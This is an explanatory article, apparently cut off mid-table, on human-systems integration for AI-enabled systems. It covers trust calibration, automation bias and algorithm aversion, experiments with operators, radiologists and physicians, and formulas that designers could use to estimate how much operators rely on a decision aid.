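# Human-systems integration for AI-enabled systems: how operators and machines together earn or lose trust

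## What human-systems integration is and why trustworthiness is said to depend on it

Human-systems integration (HSI) is the engineering and management work that fits a system to the people who operate, maintain and command it, from the first requirement to retirement. The US Army gave the practice its modern form in the 1980s, and engineers now apply it to AI-enabled systems. These are systems that work wholly or partly by AI, including their hardware, software and interface. Advocates of HSI hold that studying the software alone cannot show whether an AI-enabled system deserves trust or whether people will use it ethically, because both depend on the people who operate it.

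Most of the formal procedure comes from the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, cockpits and laboratory experiments.

### The seven domains

The governing US document is Department of Defense Instruction 5000.95. Its glossary, which the Department of War's *Human Systems Integration* web page reproduces, defines HSI as a "systems engineering process and program management effort" that analyses, designs and assesses what a system needs across seven domains. An imaginary decision aid aboard a mine-hunting ship can illustrate these domains. Software scans sonar images of the seabed and classifies each object it finds as a mine or as harmless. A sonar operator looks at each classification and decides whether the ship should send out a disposal vehicle or sail on.

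| Domain | What it covers | A question about the mine-hunting aid |
|---|---|---|
| Human factors engineering | Fitting displays, controls and tasks to human senses and reasoning | Does the on-screen marker hide the part of the image the operator needs to see? |
| Manpower | How many people the system needs | Can one operator per watch check every object? |
| Personnel | The aptitudes and experience those people need | Can a sailor who has never read raw sonar spot a false alarm? |
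| Training | Instruction and practice | Does the course include cases where the aid is wrong? |
| Safety and occupational health | Accidents, injury and illness | Who handles the explosive charges, and how tired are they? |
| Force protection and survivability | Protecting the crew from attack and from friendly fire | How long must the ship linger in a minefield while the operator checks? |
| Habitability | Living and working conditions | Do noise, heat and broken sleep leave the operator alert at four in the morning? |

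The domains affect one another, and much of HSI consists of making the tradeoffs between them explicit. If the navy cuts the watch from two operators to one, the remaining operator has more work, and the designers must then reduce it with a better display, a longer training course or a slower ship. The department's stated aim is the best total performance at the lowest total cost of ownership, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) gives the same two aims. Neither statement mentions trust or ethics. HSI began with performance and cost, and the argument that trustworthiness depends on it came later.

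Human-systems integration started as the Army's Manpower and Personnel Integration programme, MANPRINT. According to the U.S. Army (2014), General Max Thurman, then vice chief of staff, set up its directorate in 1986 to deal with "systematic inattention to human issues", and the Office of the Secretary of Defense adopted the idea a year later under its present name. Booher (1987), in *Human Performance in a Technical Society*, argued that the country could reduce safety risks and manpower costs while raising performance only if it took account of what people can and cannot do. Other countries divide the field into slightly different domains. According to *Human Systems Integration*, an article in SEBoK, an online systems engineering handbook, the British standard has a social and organisational domain where the original Army list had soldier survivability.

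*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that does research for the US government, describes a cycle in attention to HSI. A run of disasters creates demand for HSI specialists, accidents become rarer, organisations grow complacent and cut the budget, and the disasters return. The study's recent examples are the US Navy's destroyer collisions in the Pacific, the Boeing 737 Max crashes and the false missile warning in Hawaii. The cycle is an observation by experienced testers, who did not quantify it. The US Congress has since given HSI firmer standing. The 2025 defence authorization act requires HSI planning as instruction 5000.95 defines it, according to GTRI (2025), a research institute at Georgia Tech.

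### Trust, reliance and what lies behind them

Razin and Alexander (2024) report in *Developing AI Trust*, an introduction for military testers, that researchers have published more than a hundred definitions of trust in technology and over 60 ways to measure it. Readers need only a few distinctions to follow the argument.

Trust is a person's belief that they can depend on a system when the outcome is uncertain and matters. Trustworthiness is the degree to which the system deserves that belief in a stated use. A mine-hunting aid, for example, may deserve a good deal of trust over flat sand but very little over a rocky bottom full of lobster pots. An operator relies on the system when they follow its output or leave the task to it.

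Trust and reliance usually occur together, but not always. Porter and colleagues note that troops leave behind, switch off or ignore many pieces of fielded equipment, regardless of the rules. Conversely, Razin and Alexander point out that an operator overwhelmed by information may follow a system only because they lack the capacity to do anything else.

Calibrated trust rises and falls with how well the system performs in the conditions at hand. JFAC, the Pentagon's centre for software and hardware assurance, describes it as a match between one party's willingness to trust and the other's trustworthiness. Without that match, the operator follows the system when it is wrong (overreliance) or rejects it when it is right (underreliance). A common route to overreliance is automation bias, in which operators rely on the system's output instead of doing their own checks, and so adopt its errors.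 A programme should therefore not try to maximise trust. If a sonar aid is reliable over sand but not over rock, an operator who trusts it completely is worse placed than one who doubts it over rock.

The Patriot air-defence system is the standard military case. Razin and Alexander recount that in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries intercepted all nine of the ballistic missiles they engaged, but also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In both incidents the operators had the time and the means to recognise that the track was not a missile and stop the engagement, but they didn't because their training had taught them to trust the system. The system also misjudged friendly aircraft. It had been tested with a few intercept flights, tens of live passes and hundreds of simulated trajectories, whereas the war involved tens of thousands of friendly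 sorties, many with features that no test had included. An engineer can read the case as a failure of classification, and an HSI specialist as one of calibration. Razin and Alexander say that removing any one of several causes would have prevented the deaths.

Three further concepts explain why an operator trusts a system too much or too little. A mental model is the operator's understanding of how the system behaves, which they use to predict what it will do next. If a sonar operator believes the aid detects explosives, when it actually detects smooth round shapes, they will not understand why it flags old boilers with high confidence. Razin and Alexander make the same point with a system that is 93 percent accurate at a different task from the one the operator thinks it is doing.

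Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what comes next. For example, a ship's operator might notice an object on the seabed, judge that it is probably a mine and project that the ship will be over it in four minutes. Workload is the demand of the current tasks relative to the person's capacity to meet them. Porter and colleagues describe performance as steady across moderate workloads and dropping steeply when workload is too low or too high. Operators stop checking the aid when they are overloaded, because other tasks come first, and when they are underloaded, because nothing has happened for hours. New automation can also add work because someone has to manage it.

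### The argument for judging people and machine together

The case for making trustworthiness depend on HSI runs in four steps.

1. The outcome that matters, a cleared channel or a sunk ship, comes from the operator, the machine and the procedure together.
2. The model's score on a technical test does not predict that outcome, because the score leaves out what operators do with correct and incorrect outputs.
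3. Ethical principles such as "governable", one of the five the US military has adopted for AI, describe what people can do with a system as much as what the system does.
4. Developers and testers must therefore show trustworthiness for the combination of people, machine and procedure.

A short calculation makes the point about test scores concrete. Let *p* be the share of objects the software classifies correctly. Let *a* be the acceptance rate, the share of its correct outputs that the operator accepts, and *c* the catch rate, the share of its wrong outputs that the operator detects and corrects. Since every object either is a mine or is not, operator and software together reach the right answer in this share of cases:

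*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *c*

Suppose a new version of the software is right 95 percent of the time. Operators accept 95 percent of its correct outputs but, because its record has made them less watchful, catch only 10 percent of its mistakes. Together they are right in 90.75 percent of cases, which is worse than the software alone. An older version is right only 90 percent of the time, but its display prompts operators to check its outputs again. They accept 95 percent of its correct outputs and catch 70 percent of its mistakes, so together they are right in 92.5 percent of cases. These invented figures show only that the software's accuracy does not by itself determine how often the pair is right. Experiments are needed to measure how often operators accept correct outputs and catch mistakes in practice.

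Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, another IDA paper, cites software for reading mammograms and other medical images that helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments. In clinics it raised costs and found no more cancers, and some patients fared worse. This is good evidence against relying on a technical score, but it also casts doubt on the idea that adding people to the test is enough, because the controlled experiments already included physicians. Tate reports the usual explanation, the "laboratory effect", in which people who know they are in an experiment behave differently from people at work.

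The point about ethics is sound for some principles and weaker for others. Razin and Alexander describe governability as the "ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". A stop button gives that ability only to an operator who notices the behaviour, understands that it is unintended, and has the authority and time to press it. Reliability, another of the five principles, depends largely on the machine, and a laboratory can measure much of it with no operator present.

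### A strong reading and a weak one

The claim that trustworthiness depends on human-systems integration (HSI) can be read in two ways. On the strong reading, only the combination of operators and machines can be trustworthy, so it is a mistake to call a piece of software trustworthy by itself. On the weak reading, a component can be trustworthy by itself, but people need HSI to use it well.

Tate is the clearest source for the strong reading. Tate defines a system as trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions: when used correctly, it dependably does its job well; when used correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things; and the people meant to work with it will dependably use it correctly. A self-driving car that occasionally requires sudden, decisive action from a driver after hours of boredom fails the third condition, however good its software is. Razin and Alexander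 likewise hold that testers cannot assess trustworthiness apart from users. In *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a workshop series on autonomous systems, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) call for assurance to be interpreted for a team of humans and machines.

The weak reading also has official support. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025), written for the Pentagon's developmental testers, adopts a definition from the US standards institute NIST: trustworthiness is the degree to which an information system can be expected to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its data. The paper treats trust as something in the human mind. Its proposed metric uses checklists to score a programme's development choices, and the last scoring comes before the test strategy is written. Several items concern users, such as whether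 end users helped to shape the requirements and whether they can report faults, but a system could score well before any operator had used it on the job.

Part of the disagreement is over the word "trustworthy". Two of Tate's three conditions begin with "when employed correctly", so engineers can gather much of the evidence for them from the machine alone, and those who hold the weak reading accept that misuse causes accidents. The two readings differ in practice when something changes on the human side. Suppose the navy moves the mine-hunting aid from veteran sonar crews to reservists with two weeks' training. On the weak reading, the aid is as trustworthy as before and the navy has a training problem. On the strong reading, the earlier evidence is no longer enough to call the aid trustworthy, and the navy needs new evidence before it sails. The strong reading requires more testing, and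 it also rules out the common excuse that the system was fine and the operator failed.

Tate's remedy is to talk less about trust. Developers often promise to "build in" trust, which Tate considers a mistake because trust is something other people have, and each group needs different grounds for it. A commander wants justified confidence before authorising use. An operator needs to know when to rely on the system, which takes interface design and training as well as test results. The public may respond to facts that would not interest a regulator. When American Airlines brought back the 737 Max, for example, it told the press that the captain's wife was on the first flight.

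Tate proposes the term "assured" in place of "trusted". A system is assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. The justification comes from an assurance case, a set of explicit arguments, each backed by evidence, that the system is trustworthy enough for its intended use. Safety and cybersecurity engineers already write such cases. For the mine-hunting aid, one claim might be that operators with a stated level of training catch a stated share of missed mines at night. The case would have to include the trial that supports this claim and the level of confidence it provides. The purpose of testing is then to produce the evidence the arguments lack. Tate illustrates the need for such evidence with early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it would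 bear.

Tate also argues for doing the human work early, because the machine's side of any cooperation with people is built into its hardware and software. Later changes to training or the interface therefore generally cannot fix a bad division of work between the two.

### Will better machines make the operator matter less?

A sceptic could accept this argument for today's systems but expect it to stop applying as machines become more reliable and autonomous. The sceptic thinks operators matter because unreliable machines need supervision. As that need declines, money spent on displays and crew trials would do more good if it were spent on software. The direction of military development gives this view some support. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) prepares developmental testers for the challenges of "removing or greatly reducing involvement of human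 operators". Yet the department's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists HSI and calibrated trust among the areas where testing is critical, in part because it helps avoid costly rework.

The formula above supports the sceptic. If the software's accuracy rises to 99 percent while operators still accept 95 percent of its correct outputs and catch 10 percent of its mistakes, then in every thousand objects they correct one wrong classification and reject about fifty right ones. Together, the operator and software are right 94.15 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for the software alone, so the obvious advice is to remove the operator. Some of the sceptic's arguments come from HSI specialists themselves. Porter and colleagues write that humans are notoriously bad at watching for rare events over long periods, and they urge "extreme skepticism" when a programme adds human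 oversight as an afterthought to cover a system's deficiencies.

However, autonomy leaves fewer chances to correct a bad input. Suppose a planner gives a minesweeper the wrong search area. On a crewed ship, the navigator or sonar operator may notice within the hour. An autonomous vessel can sweep the wrong area flawlessly and report the job done, and the next convoy then sails down a lane that nobody has cleared. The formula doesn't account for this failure because it covers only what happens after someone has set the task.

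Porter and colleagues, writing about testing, reach a similar conclusion. They argue that even a fully autonomous system has a human somewhere in its chain of decisions, if only to give the first order, and that when the operator gives an order and then turns their attention elsewhere, the critical moment is when the order is given. They propose that testers measure how often the system starts a different task from the one the operator intended, and whether the operator can tell which task it is carrying out.

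This reply gives no reason to keep a person checking each sonar contact, and it moves the human contribution from supervision to planning and command. Software might also learn to flag an implausible search area, which would restore some of the lost chances for correction. But the reply does show that a low machine error rate doesn't make people irrelevant, because even a machine that never errs will carry out a mistaken order as given.

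Experiments could settle much of both disputes. To decide between the strong and weak readings, testers could rank several versions of the same software by technical score, then rank them again by results with different crews, displays and training courses. If the order stays the same throughout, a component's score carries over from one crew to the next, and the weak reading is good enough in practice. If software with a higher technical score sometimes gives worse results, as in the invented figures, only tests of the whole combination can support a verdict. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) observes that testing has concentrated on the performance of the technical artefact and neglected how it is integrated with operators, so the second ranking is more likely to be missing.

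Testing the sceptic's forecast that operators will come to matter less would require tracking a family of systems as they grow more reliable and more autonomous. If the forecast is right, the gap in results between good crews and poor ones should shrink towards zero, and so should the number of serious failures per mission that begin with an order, a setting or a handover. The test should use this number rather than the human share of failures, because that share rises whenever machine faults become rarer, even if people make no more mistakes than before. The mammography experience suggests that the data should come from ordinary work or something very close to it, but in 2020 Topcu and colleagues reported a lack of testbeds and methods for measuring human-machine teams in settings as complex as the real ones.

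## Estimating how operators will rely on a decision aid

The worked example used invented acceptance and catch rates. A designer planning a real aid needs measured rates before a prototype exists, because crew size and the division of work depend on them. Researchers have been giving people deliberately wrong advice since the 1990s, and the designer can use their results for a first estimate. But participants followed less than a tenth of the wrong advice in one experiment and about two-thirds in another, so the designer has to work out which experiments resemble the task at hand.

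Overreliance produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when the aid marks an old boiler as a mine and the operator sends out the disposal vehicle. If the aid passes over a real mine and the operator sails on, that is an error of omission, which means missing something because the aid did not flag it. The crew soon learns of the first error because the vehicle comes back with a photograph of a boiler, but nothing on the screen reveals the second.

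### What people do when the aid is wrong

In the classic experiment, published in 1999, 80 students worked through a simplified flight simulation. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, the aid failed to announce six of 100 events and recommended the wrong action on another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could err and that the gauges and map never did, so it was sensible to believe the gauges whenever they conflicted with the aid.

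Students with the aid did better overall than students without it, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. They handled about 83 of the 88 events that the aid got right, compared with 72 for the unaided students, and this gain outweighed their extra errors on the twelve that it got wrong. Of the six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, while unaided students missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong recommendations, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated these errors as a warning about modern cockpits.

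Professionals make omission errors too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with the AI. The study was small, and its organisers deliberately included many errors in the set, but the readers showed the same pattern as the students.

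For errors of commission, the best-known medical experiment is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, twelve were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

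| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions did not come from an AI system, no patient was at risk, and no hospital would buy a product that erred in 12 of 40 cases. The table therefore shows the effect of experience more reliably than it shows how often radiologists make mistakes at work.

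Even the effect of experience varies between tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are weak, bulging arteries. When the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 23.3 percent of readings, compared with 63.3 percent without the AI. The very experienced readers stayed at 63.3 percent. Each percentage rests on only 30 readings, so a designer could expect very experienced operators to resist wrong advice better than novices, but shouldn't count on them to resist it every time.

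### Why they stop checking

Checking takes effort, and a person with several displays to watch has limited attention. Students in Skitka's study who had the aid seem to have watched the gauges less, but they tracked the target no better than those without it and found the session just as hard. The aid therefore does not seem to have helped them move their attention to other work.

Learned trust is another cause, because a good record makes people less watchful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. However, people can rely even on an aid they do not rate highly. Students in Skitka's experiment estimated that the aid's announcements were about 81 percent reliable, when the true figure was 94 percent,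 and still followed most of its wrong recommendations. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, cites an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays despite a warning that the system was unreliable. A designer therefore cannot predict from a trust questionnaire how often operators will check the aid's advice.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes automation bias as a mental shortcut from automation bias as overtrust. Showing operators the aid's error record should help if they trust the aid too much, but operators who are taking a shortcut may know the record and still not look at the raw image. The students' behaviour is closer to a shortcut.

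Time pressure and difficulty also make people rely more on the aid. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An adviser then made a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

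With an AI adviser, participants changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds varied the time allowed but also hid more of the aircraft, so the difference can't be attributed to time pressure alone. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised the rate of changed answers by 1.7 points.

Horowitz and Kahn also found that reliance on the algorithm rose and then fell with knowledge of AI. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers in 20 percent of cases, those with a moderate amount in 25 percent, and those with the most in 16 percent. They suggest that people who know a little about AI are impressed by it but don't yet know its limits. Their measure counts changes to correct and wrong answers alike, so it shows how much each group relied on the algorithm but not how often that reliance was mistaken.

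The last mechanism is diffused responsibility, in which each person assumes that someone or something else is checking. Adding a second crew member, the natural remedy, did not help in a simulator study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. Two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong directives. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong directives but no less likely to miss events. In another simulator experiment, reported in *Automation Bias* by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots performed no better when the experimenters made them accountable for their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots tend to feel accountable.

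Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots often reported remembering cues that had never appeared. Interviews after an exercise are therefore weak evidence that operators checked what they say they checked.

### Cadets and simulated drone strikes

The nine-country experiment used ordinary adults, and soldiers may behave differently. Kahn and colleagues repeated it in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the original experiment. The comparison covered only the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's features against a guide.

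Cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9 percent of rounds, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. These percentages appear to understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the denominator seems to be every easier round with an AI adviser, including those where the advice was right. (With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of an AI adviser, one would expect about 524 such rounds, which is close to the cadets' total of 516.) In a regression restricted to wrong advice, the predicted rates are 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

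By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public did. Kahn and colleagues think the academy's training is probably responsible but do not claim to have proved it. The cadets were volunteers, took the test three years after the public did, and got 77 percent correct in practice against the public's 52 percent. The regression adjusts for practice scores, which makes skill a less likely explanation, but it can't adjust for people becoming more familiar with AI over those three years. The experiment did not test errors of omission.

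*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people followed a machine far more readily. Participants saw eight greyscale aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, some marked with a symbol for enemies and others with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants recalled which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, decided again, and chose whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the robot's opinion was random, and they were not told during the task whether they had been right.

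The first experiment had 135 participants, and the second, an online version, had 423. When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 percent in the second. Accuracy in these trials fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 percent in the second. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants changed their minds in 67.9 percent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1 percent of disagreements with a machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

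Deferring to a partner one believes to be better at the task is reasonable, so it is harsh to call all of this overtrust. The participants were unsure of themselves, with an average confidence of about 55 percent, and could not have known that the robot was guessing. The more worrying finding for a designer is that participants who kept their answers after the robot agreed became about 16 percentage points more confident, even though its agreement was due to chance. Radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* responded similarly. When their confidence changed but their rating did not, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

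The reversal rates are not directly comparable with the cadets' figures, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, while the cadets' figures include cases where the cadet had already made the adviser's mistake and had no reason to switch. Still, the gap is large, most likely because the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while the drone participants had only a fading memory. Sánchez offers a similar hypothesis for medicine. A radiologist can check a prompt on a scan by looking at the marked spot, but checking a complete diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning as making one. None of these experiments varied only the ease of checking, but a designer should still ask first how easily operators can check the aid's advice.

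### Rejecting good advice

Underreliance can also kill. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that output with their own wrong judgment. The Patriot crews in Iraq made the opposite mistake of overreliance, and a design that reduces one of these mistakes may encourage the other.

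Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015 for the rejection of good automated advice. In their experiments, people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) describes the same sequence in aviation, where people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect and then quickly lose trust when it makes its first mistakes.

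The cadet study's figures on algorithm aversion cannot be used to estimate how often people reject correct advice. Kahn and colleagues report aversion in 44.4 percent of cadets' rounds and 45.1 percent of the public's, but the advice was right in only about half the rounds. If all the cadets' aversion rounds were rejections of correct advice, cadets would have rejected such advice nearly nine times in ten. More probably, the count includes rounds in which a cadet already had the right answer and kept it.

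In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in a psychology magazine, suggests that people underrely on aids because they want to contribute to decisions they are responsible for, underestimate how accurate the system is, and prefer advice from humans. Skitka's students did underestimate their aid. The evidence that people prefer human advice is less consistent. Horowitz and Kahn's participants were more easily swayed by a human than by an algorithm when the adviser was extensively tested, but less easily when it was still in testing. The cadets responded to how the testing was described, and hardly at all to whether the adviser was human. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

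False alarms are a more practical cause, and a designer can estimate them with arithmetic. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of life-threatening reactions to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it detected 33 percent of sepsis cases and raised no alert for 83 percent of the patients without sepsis. About 88 percent of its alerts were false. Those figures imply that roughly 65 stays in every thousand involved sepsis. The model would flag about 21 of those 65, along with about 159 of the other 935. Even a modest error rate among patients without sepsis produces more false alerts than true ones, because there are so many more of those patients.

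A nurse who answers seven false alerts for every real one has good reason to respond more slowly to the next. Hobbs and Li say that high rates of false or nuisance alarms can lead people to switch a system off. They cite a pilot who said that one mistake by an automatic ground-collision avoidance system would probably make pilots turn it off. The engineers of the version now used on the F-16 accepted later rescues so that pilots would leave the system on. It takes control only after a human pilot would already have pulled up. By 2023, it had saved 13 pilots.

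How unreliable can an aid be before people are better off without it? Let *u* be the operator's accuracy when working alone. Using the earlier formula, the aid raises accuracy only if its own accuracy *p* is greater than

(*u* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*)

Students in Skitka's study were right on 83.7 percent of events without the aid. With it, they were right on 94.4 percent of the events that the aid got right (*a*) and 47.0 percent of those that it got wrong (*c*). At these rates, the aid improves accuracy only if it is right on more than about 77 percent of events. It was right on 88 percent, so it helped. In 2007 Wickens and Dixon pooled earlier experiments and found a similar threshold of about 70 percent reliability, below which people tended to do worse with a diagnostic aid than without one.

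Neither number is fixed. The threshold depends on how accurate people are without the aid. A veteran who is right 93 percent of the time, and who handles the aid exactly as the students did, would need an aid that is right 97 percent of the time. The calculation also assumes that *a* and *c* stay the same as the aid gets worse, although people who keep seeing errors check more. And it counts a missed mine as no worse than a wasted trip by the disposal vehicle.

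### Physicians and language models

Most of these experiments used aids that gave a label or an alarm. A language model instead gives a paragraph of fluent argument, and physicians may find it harder to spot a mistake there. Two recent randomised trials tested this with deliberate errors.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent.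 After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Because only half the recommendations contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large.

About 70 percent of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial therefore extends the older findings to advice that people must choose to read. It also shows that physicians can still be misled after a 20-hour course, but it can't show whether the course helped because it had no untrained comparison group.

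Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the effect in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of them also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. That half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Reliance can thus respond to information about the case at hand, but the physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped.

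Physicians may also fail to use a language model when it is right. In a trial Sánchez describes, 50 physicians scored 76 percent with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while the model alone scored 92 percent. The researchers suggested that some physicians had dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they did not test this. Poor prompting could also explain the result.

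There is less military evidence on advice of this kind. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often doubted that an AI adviser understood morality, and none described following it blindly. These findings seem more reassuring than those of the drone experiment, but they rest on what people said about their reasons. Skitka's students also had modest opinions of an aid, yet they followed it most of the time.

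### Making the estimate

The table lists the features that a designer can usually know before anything exists, with the direction in which each seems to push reliance.

| Feature | Effect on reliance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Operator can check the output quickly | Less following of wrong advice | Plausible, but rests on comparing different experiments |
| Operator has long experience of the task | Less following of wrong advice | Fairly good for radiologists; the size of the effect varies |
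| Hard cases or little time | More reliance | Good for direction: 9,000 adults, with an effect of a few points |
| Long run of correct outputs | More reliance, fewer checks | Good: a review of many experiments |
| Description of the aid as well tested | More reliance | Small effect in the public; cadets switched nearly twice as often |
| Visible errors or frequent false alarms | Less reliance, including on correct outputs | Good in the laboratory; in aviation, partly pilots' own statements |
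| A second person on watch | No clear change | One simulator experiment |
| Humanlike appearance | Slightly more reliance | One online experiment |

The direction of an effect carries over from students and the public to trained operators better than its size does. Cadets, radiologists, physicians and pilots all made the errors that students made, but the cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public did. A rate measured in the laboratory could be too low or too high for working operators. Experimenters insert far more errors than a good aid makes, and operators who rarely see a mistake may be less likely to catch one. But an operator whose own ship is at risk may check more carefully than a student working for course credit.

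For the mine-hunting aid, a designer could proceed as follows.

1. Estimate how many alarms will be real. Suppose that ten objects in every thousand are mines, and that the aid flags 95 percent of mines and 5 percent of harmless objects. It will then raise about 50 false alarms for every nine or ten mines it finds, and the designer should expect operators to start ignoring it.
2. For each kind of error, write down what the operator could check the output against and how long that would take. A false alarm directs the operator to a spot on the sonar image. A missed mine doesn't, so the estimates for the two should be separate.
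3. Choose a range for the catch rate. Where checking is slow or the aid gives no prompt, 20 to 50 percent covers most of the results from radiologists and from Skitka's students. Use the table to decide which end of the range is more likely, and do not add its effects together, because nobody has measured them in combination.
4. Put both ends of the range into the formula. With an aid that is right 90 percent of the time and operators who accept 95 percent of its correct outputs, a catch rate of 20 percent gives 87.5 percent correct overall, and a catch rate of 50 percent gives 90.5. If sonar operators alone are right 89 percent of the time, the aid may help or harm, and the published experiments can't settle which.
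5. In that case, run a small trial with made-up outputs. Dratsch and colleagues had no AI system, and the robot in the drone experiment was guessing. A few dozen recorded sonar images, some with wrong labels and some with the mine left unmarked, would let the designer measure how real sonar operators respond before anyone writes the software.

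## Deciding whether an operator should share the decision

The estimate for the mine-hunting aid compared sonar operators who have the aid with those who don't. It left out a third arrangement, in which the aid decides alone. Operators overrule correct outputs as well as wrong ones, so a designer has to justify including an operator in the decision, as with any other part of the system. The third arrangement is easy to overlook because a person who can overrule the machine seems an obvious safeguard.

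### Combinations against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes, or separate comparisons of performance, from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together.

The analysis used Hedges' g to put accuracy, error and quality scores on one scale. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are, with a small correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that the human-machine combination scored 2.3 points lower on average than the alternative.

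Human-AI combinations outperformed people working alone by 0.64. Vaccaro and colleagues call this human augmentation. They reserve the word synergy for outperforming both people alone and AI alone, which the average combination did not do.

| Effect sizes included | Combination against the better of human or AI alone (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks (choosing from set options) | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
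| Creation tasks (open-ended content) | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| People better than AI alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
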